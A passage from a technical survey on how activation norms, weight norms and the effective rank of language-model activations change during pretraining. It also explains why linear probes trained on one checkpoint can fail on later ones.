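The sink ratio may be misleading here. Chen and colleagues compute theirs only from the attention of the first 64 positions. If Sun, Canziani and colleagues did the same, they measured attention only at positions where these models had received no loss. Later tokens, which did receive loss, may still have attended heavily to the first token. Measuring the gradient at the first token in a model of this kind would settle the question.

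## How activation norms change during pretraining

Massive activations give a few tokens extremely large activation norms. Ordinary tokens' norms also change during pretraining, more because of normalisation and the optimizer than because of attention sinks.

"Norm growth" can refer to three different things. Activations usually get longer across layers within a forward pass. Weights often get larger over the course of training. And activations at a given layer may be longer or shorter at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one. Of these, only the third can make a probe trained on one checkpoint less accurate on another. The first two don't imply such a change, and a model can show both while its activations at a given layer shrink during training.

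### Growth with depth

If a block writes a vector $u$ at right angles to the activation $h$, then $\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2$, so the activation gets longer. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work out the simplest case. If the embedding has length 1 and each write has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything before it, the activation after $l$ writes has length

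$$\lVert h_l\rVert = \sqrt{1+l}.$$

If an activation starts at length 1 and each write also has length 1, then after $l = 99$ writes its length is 10 if every write is perpendicular to it, and $1+l$, or 100, if every write points along it. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so activations stay the same length only if the writes systematically cancel part of what is already there.

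Figliolia and Millidge trained pairs of language models with 18 to 40 layers on 50 billion tokens each. In each pair, one model was a standard transformer. The other set the length of each layer's write to a fraction of the activation's current length and removed the part of the write parallel to the activation. At 18 layers, activation norms in the standard model were about 120 times those in the modified one. The modified models also reached a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest improvement at 40 layers. This fits the idea that later layers in a standard model have difficulty changing the direction of an activation that has already grown long, though the redesign changed several things at once.

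### Growth of the weights

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the weights of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, at 104 checkpoints during pretraining. The norm of the encoder's weights, taken as one long vector, grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, and the fit was nearly perfect. The norm grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones. The direction of the vector settled quickly, with the cosine between successive checkpoints approaching 1. The weight norm also grew in smaller transformers with 38 million parameters.

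Only the matrices that write to the residual stream affect its scale directly, so larger weights don't necessarily make activations longer. If the query and key matrices both double in scale, the attention scores quadruple and attention becomes sharper, but the residual stream vectors don't have to get longer.

Merrill and colleagues also multiplied all the weights of several trained models by 1,000 and compared the activations before and after. In the last layer of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. For most models with random weights, it was about 0. T5 and XLNet were therefore already close to the limit approached as weights grow, in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens.

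### Why the loss doesn't fix the scale

Suppose a model normalises the input of every block and of the final layer that scores the next token. Let $w$ be the vector of all weights that write to the residual stream, which are the token embeddings and the last matrix of every attention and feed-forward part, along with any biases. Suppose we multiply $w$ by a constant $c > 0$.

Multiplying the embedding $h_0$ and every block's output by a constant $c > 0$ makes every activation $c$ times as long but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The first block normalises its input, and $c\,h_0$ normalises to the same vector as $h_0$, so the block computes the same output as before, now multiplied by $c$. The activation after it is therefore $c\,h_1$. The same happens at every later block, and the final normalisation removes the factor $c$.

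The loss $L$ therefore satisfies $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

$$w\cdot g = 0, \qquad g = \nabla L(w).$$

The gradient is perpendicular to $w$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then always lengthens $w$:

$$\lVert w-\eta g\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, w\cdot g + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

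If $w$ has length 10 and each step has length 1, the first step increases the length of $w$ to about 10.05, and 300 steps increase it to 20. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, yet the loss doesn't depend on the length of $w$.

The argument requires that the constant $\epsilon$ in the normalisation be negligible and that the model use separate matrices for embedding tokens and for scoring them. If it uses the same matrix for both, multiplying the embeddings by $c$ also multiplies the scores by $c$, which changes the predictions.

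Under plain gradient descent, growth slows as $\lVert w\rVert$ increases. Multiplying $w$ by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$, so each step adds an amount to $\lVert w\rVert^2$ that is proportional to $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$ if nothing else changes. As a result, $\lVert w\rVert$ grows as $t^{1/4}$.

In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) attached extra learnable factors to the weight matrices of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and did not apply weight decay to these factors. The root mean square of the block outputs rose over training, and the large activations eventually made some runs diverge. Applying a weight decay of only 0.002 to the factors stopped the growth.

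Velikanov and colleagues also forced the feed-forward matrices to be larger or smaller than usual, and the outputs of the other blocks changed to match. This shows that the loss constrains the relative sizes of the blocks' outputs, even though it doesn't constrain their common scale.

### What Adam and weight decay change

Because Adam scales each weight's update by its own divisor, its step is generally not perpendicular to $w$. Suppose $w = (3, 1)$ and $g = (1, -3)$, which are perpendicular. Adam's first step is proportional to $(-1, 1)$, and a small step in that direction shortens $w$. With $w = (1, 3)$ and $g = (3, -1)$, the step has the same direction but lengthens $w$.

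Under Adam, smaller gradients also don't slow the growth, because they don't shorten the steps. If the steps have constant length and are perpendicular to $w$ on average, each one adds the same amount to $\lVert w\rVert^2$, so $\lVert w\rVert$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$.

This matches T5, which Google trained with AdaFactor, a relative of Adam. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine between the optimizer's steps and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0, while the steps grew only slightly longer. Under the same theory, the norm could have grown as fast as $e^{\sqrt t}$ if the steps had pointed along the weights. But the low cosine doesn't show that scale symmetry caused the growth, because a random step in a space of millions of weights would also be nearly perpendicular to the weights.

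Weight decay pulls in the other direction. With decay coefficient $\lambda$, each step first shrinks the weights by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. If Adam then moves each of $n$ weights by about $\eta$ in a random direction, the average change is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 \;\to\; (1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2 n .$$

The two effects balance when $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \eta^2 n$, so the root mean square of the weights settles at

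$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} .$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about 0.04. The size of the weights then depends on these two settings, which the developers chose, and hardly at all on the training text.

Velikanov and colleagues tested this by running AdamW on random numbers instead of gradients, with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay as in real training. The size of the simulated output matrix followed that of the real one exactly under strong weight decay and closely under weak decay. They also found the $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ scaling with Muon.

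The balance takes time to establish. In the example, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ approaches its settled value with a time constant of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$, or about 17,000 steps. If the learning rate then falls to a ninth of its value, the settled size falls to a third of what it was, but the time constant rises to 150,000 steps. The weights are therefore probably still shrinking near the end of a run, and never reach the settled size.

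For a model that normalises the input to each block, this suggests that activation norms grow early in pretraining, level off, and shrink as the learning rate falls. The weight-decay experiments on massive activations are consistent with this at the sink token, where the median coordinate fell with weight decay and kept rising without it. The prediction is only approximate, because the norm of the vector a block adds to the residual stream also depends on how well successive matrices align.

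The $\sqrt t$ growth in T5 is a poor guide to recent models. In small models trained with AdamW, Merrill and colleagues found that weights still grew with a weight decay of 0.01, a common default, but that a large enough decay prevented growth. Velikanov and colleagues used a decay of 0.1.

### Models that normalise a block's output

Some models normalise what a block writes instead of what it reads:

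$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \gamma\odot\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ holds one learned gain per coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have this design. The length of a write is now about $\sqrt d$ times the root mean square of the gains, however large the matrices inside $F_\ell$ are. Those matrices can grow throughout training without lengthening the activations. The gains and the embeddings set the scale instead.

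The output of these blocks depends on the length of their input, so doubling every activation would change the attention scores and so the predictions. The loss therefore constrains the scale of the activations in such a model, unless the model also normalises its queries and keys. OLMo 2 normalises both, so its predictions depend only weakly on scale, through the feed-forward layers.

The usual balance between noise and weight decay doesn't apply to the gains. Figliolia and Millidge point out that developers typically exempt them from weight decay, so later layers can raise their gains to have more effect, which quickly increases activation norms. The gains can also shrink, which shrinks every activation in the model.

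### Measured norms across checkpoints

There are few published figures for the activation norms of ordinary tokens at successive checkpoints. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and repeated their analysis on Apertus-8B. They report that the scale of the residual stream varies substantially over pretraining, so they set the length of their steering vectors as a fraction of the average activation norm in the model being steered.

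The average norm depends on which tokens are included. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the last token of each prompt, which avoids the position where massive activations usually occur. An average over all tokens includes that position. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm at the first position spikes to 310 times the usual level at layer 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and to 11 times at layer 7 in Gemma-3-12b. In a text of 128 tokens, one token with 310 times the norm of the others raises the average norm to about 3.4 times the median.

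### How activation scale misled a probing study

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies how a concept's representation changes after a probe can already detect it. The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000. At each of the 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish the two sentences in each of 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 94% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed.

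To get a measure that kept changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and raised its standard deviation $\sigma$ in steps from 0.1 to 100. The critical noise $\sigma^*$ is the smallest level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. A layer with a low critical noise counts as fragile. The last two columns of the table give the average critical noise over the early layers and over the late layers.

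| Step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Critical noise, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 1.4 | 10.0 |

The root mean square of the activations grows with depth, from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ is therefore nearly eight times as large as an early-layer activation but about the same size as a late-layer one. This may partly explain why late layers seem more robust to the noise than early ones, by a factor of 15 at step 10,000 and 7 at step 36,000.

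In a simple model, the probe's weight vector has length 1 and the scores of the two groups lie a distance $\delta$ on either side of the threshold. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate adds noise with the same standard deviation to the score, so the accuracy is $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Accuracy falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $4\delta$. If all activations become eight times as long, $\delta$ also becomes eight times as large, and so does the noise needed to lower accuracy to 60%, even though the groups are no easier to tell apart.

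Reblitz-Richardson found this confound and corrected for it by rescaling each layer's activations at each checkpoint to a root mean square of 1, then refitting the probe and repeating the test. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2 and stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, the layers were no longer in order of robustness. The remaining factor of 2 may not reflect robustness either, since layers also differ in how their variance is spread over directions, which rescaling doesn't correct for.

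Rescaling also removed a downward trend over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the rescaled critical noise, averaged over all layers, rose from 13.8 to 15.0. In raw units it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which makes the representation look increasingly fragile.

Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless recommends raw noise levels for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer, arguing that the scale is the same there. The study's own results are inconsistent with this. The raw critical noise should roughly equal the rescaled critical noise times the root mean square of the activations. Dividing the raw value by the rescaled one gives a typical root mean square of about 1.3 at step 4,000 and 0.3 at step 36,000, a roughly fourfold drop. The same calculation gives a fivefold drop for a second probe, which covers sentences whose moral meaning depends on several words together. These figures are rough because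 they average over layers and the noise levels are coarse.

Another experiment in the study also suggests that activation norms decline during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 on three different sets of texts, and the resulting models' activations had an average root mean square of 2.2 to 2.5. The figures for growth with depth are much lower, reaching at most 1.66 in the last layer. A decline during pretraining would explain the difference, though fine-tuning may also have lengthened the activations somewhat. In OLMo 2, such a decline would have to come mainly from smaller gains or embeddings, or from writes that cancel each other more.

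Scale also affected the comparison between the fine-tuned models. The model trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" had the lowest critical noise, and its activations were about 10% smaller than those of the other two. The other models tolerated 42% and 60% more noise in raw units, and 28% and 36% more after rescaling. Rescaling therefore removed between a third and two-fifths of the relative gap. Reblitz-Richardson says it removed about two-thirds of the raw gap, but that figure compares a difference in raw units with one in rescaled units.

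## Effective rank and the phases of the spectrum

Rescaling activations to a common length removes differences in size between checkpoints, but it doesn't change the shape of their distribution. The variance may spread over hundreds of directions at one checkpoint and lie mostly in ten at the next, and the covariance spectrum shows this difference.

### RankMe and the decay exponent

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues, and let $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be the share of the total variance along the $i$-th axis. Li and colleagues, who made the most detailed study of how the spectrum changes during pretraining, use two measures. The first is RankMe, the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

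$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If the variance is spread equally over 1,000 directions, each share is 1/1,000, the entropy is $\ln 1{,}000$, and RankMe is 1,000. If the variance of one direction then becomes 1,000 times as large, that direction holds half of the total variance, and each of the other 999 holds about 0.05%. The entropy falls to about 4.14 and RankMe to about 63.

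The other 999 directions have the same variance as before, and a probe can still read the same information from them. So a drop in effective rank may mean that many directions shrank, or only that one grew.

Other definitions of effective rank give different numbers. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is also part of IsoScore\*, gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues because it squares them. In the same example it falls from 1,000 to 4.

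The second measure is the decay exponent $\alpha$. In language models the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and a larger $\alpha$ means that the variance falls off faster from one axis to the next. With 1,000 directions, RankMe is 1,000 for $\alpha = 0$, about 180 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 for $\alpha = 2$. With 2,000 directions and $\alpha = 1$ it is about 280, so a wider model gets a higher RankMe from the same rate of decay.

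The exponent $\alpha$ is much less sensitive than RankMe to a single huge direction. In the example with one enlarged direction, a straight line fitted to all 1,000 eigenvalues on logarithmic axes is almost flat, with $\alpha \approx 0.04$. If RankMe falls while $\alpha$ hardly moves, one or two outliers are the likely cause. If both change a lot, the whole spectrum has probably changed.

### Three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia

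Li and colleagues ran 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, through successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. For each text they kept the last layer's activation at the final token. In every run, RankMe fell, rose and then fell again.

| Phase | RankMe | What happens in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls fast | The learning rate is still rising, and the model writes repetitive text |
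| Entropy-seeking | Rises 2 to 3 times | The model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

The phase names describe the direction in which the spectrum changes. The model is trained only to predict the next token, not to raise or lower the spectrum's entropy.

In the last two phases, $\alpha$ moves in the opposite direction to RankMe, falling as the variance spreads and rising as it concentrates. The three phases also appear in the intermediate layers, in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and with other text datasets, sample sizes and text lengths.

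Li and colleagues measured how closely a model follows phrase frequencies by comparing it with a simple lookup model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. They computed the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct answers. In five Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

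Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time this correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came in the compression-seeking phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that the model first learns short phrases and later learns to use long contexts. The TriviaQA gain might instead have come from training on more text, which exposes the model to more of the facts.

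The three phases may be the start of a longer sequence. OLMo-2 7B shows signs of further expansion and compression later in its run, which was more than ten times as long as Pythia's. In a separate fine-tuning experiment on OLMo-2 1B, Li and colleagues describe the longer-trained checkpoints as having higher RankMe. A late checkpoint can therefore have a higher or lower effective rank than an earlier one, depending on where each falls in the sequence.

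### What the measurements include

Li and colleagues compute RankMe from centred activations, which removes the mean offset, and from final tokens, which avoids the spikes at the first token. Both choices have a large effect. In the earlier example of a cloud with an offset of length 3, the effective rank is 1,000 with centring but would be about 2.8 without it, because the offset would count as one direction with 90% of the total. Without centring, a growing offset would therefore look like a collapse of the spectrum.

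Outlier dimensions can affect RankMe. Their number in the last layer of Pythia-12B rises late in training, but Macocco and colleagues identified them by median value, so the count doesn't show whether their variance also grew. If it did, RankMe would fall even if the other coordinates were unchanged. The accompanying rise in $\alpha$ suggests that more than a few coordinates are involved, and recomputing RankMe without the largest directions would settle whether they are.

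A second limitation is that each text contributes one activation, so RankMe describes only how texts differ from one another. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li et al., 2026) measured how much the tokens within a single document differ. It used 96 long documents, excluded the first few tokens of each and any token with an unusually large activation norm, and computed the participation ratio of the rest. In Pythia-1.4B the ratio also fell early in training, recovered, and fell again late. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on RankMe's formula or on the use of final tokens.

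In the same study, Song and colleagues replaced the weights inside the blocks of trained models with random ones, in 156 variants. Most variants with small random weights had very few effective directions in the deeper layers, while most with large ones had a great many. The size of the initial collapse in effective rank must therefore depend partly on how developers set the initial weights. The starting point matters much less after training. Eight finished models, with between 1,536 and 5,120 coordinates, all had a within-document dimension near 117.

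### A toy model that reproduces the phases

Li and colleagues explain the phases with a model that is simple enough to analyse by hand. It computes $d$ features as a linear function of its input and scores the classes, which stand for vocabulary tokens, as a linear function of the features. Let $F$ hold the features, one row per example, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns features into scores. Let $A$ hold the prediction errors, so that $A_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives class $j$ on example $i$, minus 1 if $j$ is the right answer. Gradient descent on the usual language-model loss, cross-entropy, changes the two matrices as

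$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A .$$

If the two matrices start out balanced, with $F^\top F = WW^\top$, they keep the same singular values $\sigma_i$. (The squares of these, once the features are centred, are proportional to the covariance eigenvalues.) Each singular value then changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i ,$$

where $g_i$ measures how well the current errors line up with direction $i$.

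At the start of training, the size of the most common class limits $g_i$, and the model learns the common classes first. Their features separate, and the main directions of $F$ and $W$ align. The model then becomes more confident about these classes, the features spread out, and RankMe rises. Finally, the rare classes separate too. If there are fewer feature dimensions than classes, no unused directions remain for the rare classes, so the model reuses existing ones. The leading direction grows faster than the others, and RankMe falls.

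The factor $\sigma_i$ makes large directions grow faster in absolute terms, but it can't by itself explain the final concentration, which Li and colleagues attribute to it. If $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$ both grow by 10%, they become 2.2 and 1.1, so their shares of the variance and RankMe stay the same. The variance concentrates only if $g_1$ exceeds $g_2$, which means the remaining errors line up better with the leading direction. This is plausible because rare classes reuse directions, but the equation doesn't imply it.

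The controls support the rest of the account. When all classes were equally common, or when there were nearly as many feature dimensions as classes (3 dimensions for 4 classes), RankMe kept rising after the first phase and never fell. When Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, RankMe also never fell, but it soon levelled off. Real language models meet both conditions for compression, since they have a few thousand feature dimensions for a far larger vocabulary, and word frequencies are very uneven.

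The toy model has no attention, normalisation, Adam or weight decay, and it assumes that learning one example doesn't affect the predictions on others, an assumption Li and colleagues call unrealistic. It also has only one layer of features, right before the output. It doesn't explain why the middle layers of a transformer should go through the same phases.

### The same phases in other training runs

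*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) is a close replication of the original study. Cheng and colleagues trained four copies of a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One copy started from random weights. The other three first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data consisting of bracket sequences, simple algorithms such as sorting, or logical derivations. The replication used the same measures and sampling method as the original study, with centred final-token activations from 15,000 texts.

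In all four runs, RankMe rose early and fell later, though the timing and size of the change varied between layers. They don't report an initial collapse, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps (roughly 0.4 billion tokens), so a collapse in the first few hundred steps would have fallen between two checkpoints. They trained only one full-length model per starting condition, so differences between the four runs could partly be due to chance.

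The run that started on logical derivations ended with the lowest RankMe and the highest accuracy on 17 language tasks, 87.4% compared with 77.3% for the random start. But its perplexity of 11.074 was the same as that of the run that started on bracket sequences, which had a higher RankMe. Two models can therefore predict text equally well even when their activations are concentrated to different degrees.

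*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured the entropy of the representations instead of RankMe and found a similar pattern in five Pythia-410M models. The representations compressed quickly in the earliest steps, expanded as they came to reflect the identity of individual tokens, and compressed again late in training.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to a failed replication. It estimates how much information a model's representations carry about the input and the output. In OLMo-2 7B, information about the output grew first, and then information about the input shrank, which corresponds to expansion followed by compression. A smaller model completed the expansion but never properly compressed. Its representations oscillated and drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum. The measure differs from RankMe, so this result doesn't contradict the three phases in small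 Pythia models, but it suggests that the last phase occurs less reliably than the one before it.

The phases look different when training starts from pretrained weights. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast numerical series, once from random weights and once from its language-trained weights. They computed effective rank with the RankMe formula at every position except the first. Averaged over the 28 layers, it fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps in the randomly initialised model. In the pretrained model, the average declined gradually from about 50 to about 27, although effective rank rose in the middle layers.

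A model that continues training from a finished checkpoint may therefore skip the initial collapse, but its spectrum can still change a great deal on the text it used to handle. On Wikipedia text, the pretrained model's effective rank fell from about 165 to 25 as it forgot how to predict language. Effective rank also depends on the input, since the same weights gave 50 on number series and about 165 on text.

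This experiment is also a weak test of the toy model. The forecaster had as many possible outputs as coordinates (1,024) and trained on a different loss, so the conditions for late compression were missing. Roger and colleagues describe a collapse followed by expansion in the randomly initialised model, as the toy model predicts in such a case, although the training was short.

### Whether the phases cause anything

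Li and colleagues report that accuracy on SciQ correlates negatively with RankMe across checkpoints, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 for five Pythia models and −0.62 for OLMo-2 1B. But accuracy rises through almost the whole run, so it will correlate with anything that has a trend. RankMe and accuracy rise together during the entropy-seeking phase, and the overall correlation is negative because most of the checkpoints come from the period when RankMe falls. The reported p-values match a test that treats about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model as independent observations, although neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

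The learning rate could also cause these phases, since the first coincides with its rise and the last overlaps with its decline. All Pythia sizes share the same training settings and data order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The learning rate fell linearly in OLMo 2 and along a cosine curve in Pythia, which suggests that the exact shape of the decline isn't responsible, but both schedules rise and then fall. The toy model's equations use a constant learning rate and still produce expansion followed by compression, so a changing learning rate isn't necessary in principle. Training a language model at a constant rate after warmup would test whether the decline drives the late compression in practice.

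Data order also affects the timing of the phases. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models on the same kind of data in four different orders and used a statistical model to divide each run into phases. The runs went through the same set of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. The paper derives these phases from other training statistics, so they may not match the phases of the spectrum.

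Weight decay and batch size are further candidates. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 OLMo-style models and measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into token scores. Batch size and weight decay strongly influenced this rank and can also affect performance, so a correlation between rank and performance needn't be causal. Earlier work had linked low rank to the late decline in performance of small Pythia models, but the OLMo-style models performed steadily even when their rank was very low. These results are for a weight matrix, and activations can behave differently. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the rank of the attention weights dropped sharply early in training while the effective rank of the activations rose.

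Controlled experiments on small networks suggest that a fall in rank can be a consequence of learning. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and learns the general rule only much later. In 29 runs of a small transformer, memorisation took fewer than 250 steps, and the general solution began to appear after 6,500 to 21,000. The rank of the input weights fell sharply after the general solution began to appear, regardless of when that happened. Weight decay by itself had already reduced the rank to about 60% of its initial value, with or without grokking.

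*Invariance before structure* (2026) separates the phases in another way. Networks of 500 units learned to predict the next step of a sequence, and the compression of their internal states first dipped and then rose. The dip also occurred in matched control networks without the task, but the later rise appeared only in networks that learned the task's structure over time. If language models behave the same way, we can infer little about what a model has learned from the early expansion and more from the later compression.

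Post-training changes the spectrum again, and the direction depends on the training objective. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. After that stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

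Higher compression doesn't always mean better representations, either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared layers within finished models rather than training checkpoints. The middle layers had the most compressed activations and were among the worst at matching sentences by meaning. Performance recovered in later layers, where the activations spread out again.

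### Removing the leading directions

The most important result for probes comes from an ablation by Li and colleagues. They measured a model's accuracy on SciQ after removing the 10 or 50 directions of highest variance in its activations, and again after keeping only those directions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Directions | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
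|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8% | 86.6% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| All but the top 10 | 84.9% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| All but the top 50 | 83.5% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Only the top 10 | 22.5% | 23.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the top 50 | 31.8% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 30.8% |

Removing the 10 directions with the most variance changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and accuracy rose slightly in Pythia-1B. When only those 10 directions were kept, every model did no better than guessing, and keeping the top 50 gave only 31% to 33% accuracy. The information the models need to answer science questions lies almost entirely in directions that contribute little variance.

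A direction's variance does not determine how useful its information is, because variance measures only how far activations spread, whatever the cause. In the example with one enlarged direction, suppose that two groups of texts differ along one of the small directions, with means of 0.98 and −0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The variance along that direction is 1, or 0.05% of the total. A probe on that direction separates the groups almost perfectly, since each mean is nearly five standard deviations from the midpoint. The enlarged direction has half of the total variance but may not distinguish the groups at all.

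This ablation differs from zeroing outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B in two ways that could explain the different results. Zeroing a coordinate also removes its average value, whereas removing a direction from centred activations removes only the variation around the average. The tests also differ. A bonus for common words matters when a model has to pick the next word from its whole vocabulary, and probably much less when it compares four given answers.

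The ablation covers one dataset and the models' own answers, and Li and colleagues call it preliminary. It is still evidence against the common practice of reducing activations to their leading principal components before fitting a probe. If a concept is encoded like the SciQ answers, this step discards most of the signal, and a different part of it at each checkpoint when the leading directions change. Comparing a probe fitted on all the coordinates with one fitted on the reduced ones shows how much is lost.

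## Why a frozen probe can fail when the concept has not changed

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned at an earlier checkpoint, so its errors can increase as activation geometry changes, even if the model represents the concept as well as before. Refitting the probe adjusts the weight on each direction to suit the new checkpoint. Whether the concept is unchanged depends on the definition of "unchanged", and at least three are possible here.

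### Three senses of "unchanged"

The weakest sense in which a concept can stay unchanged is separability, which means that a probe refit on the later checkpoint does as well as the original did on the earlier one. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* shows how little this can require. The researchers generated inputs from two hidden numbers and tested whether a linear probe could recover them from a small network's activations. With about 100 units or more, the probe recovered them almost perfectly even when the network had random weights. The hidden numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained with weight decay.

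So a refit probe can succeed even when training has contributed nothing to the model's representation of the concept. To help detect this, researchers can fit the same probe to activations from the model with its random starting weights, which Pythia's developers released, and train a classifier on the words of the texts alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used the second control for probes that detect unsafe requests, with a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

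In a stronger sense, a concept is unchanged if its direction is the same at both checkpoints, so that the cosine between the two difference-of-means directions is close to 1. A concept can stay separable even if its direction changes. Tsatsos compared four base models with later models trained from them. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base model's frozen probe ranked prompts almost as well on the later models as on the base model.

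Two things can distort such a cosine. A few very large coordinates can dominate it. In one of Tsatsos's models, the cosine between raw directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, so Tsatsos first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. The other problem is sampling noise. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, takes $n$ texts per group, splits them into two halves and computes the direction from each half. If the noise within the groups is independent and equal in all $d$ coordinates, the expected cosine between the two estimates is

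$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the group means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per group, $\rho$ was about 61 at the best layer and the expected cosine 0.994. Early in pretraining, a concept may be much fainter. With $\rho = 10$, 100 texts per group and 4,096 coordinates, two estimates from the same checkpoint would have an expected cosine of only 0.38. A low cosine between an early and a late checkpoint may therefore come from a noisy estimate at the early one. Varshney recommends computing the split-half cosine within each model before comparing models.

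In the strongest sense, a concept is unchanged if it plays the same causal role, so that changing an activation along the concept direction changes the model's output in the same way at both checkpoints. No probe can test this, because a probe only reads activations. Later layers might stop using a direction even though it still perfectly separates the two groups of texts. Tsatsos ran no causal test, so those results concern only separability and direction.

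### The argument, step by step

The argument that a frozen probe can fail on an unchanged concept has four steps.

1. Texts that express the concept are still separable from texts that do not. This needs only separability, and a refit probe tests it.
2. The activations have changed in some other respect, such as their mean, their length or their spread. This needs no sense of "unchanged", and anyone can measure it by running the same texts through both checkpoints.
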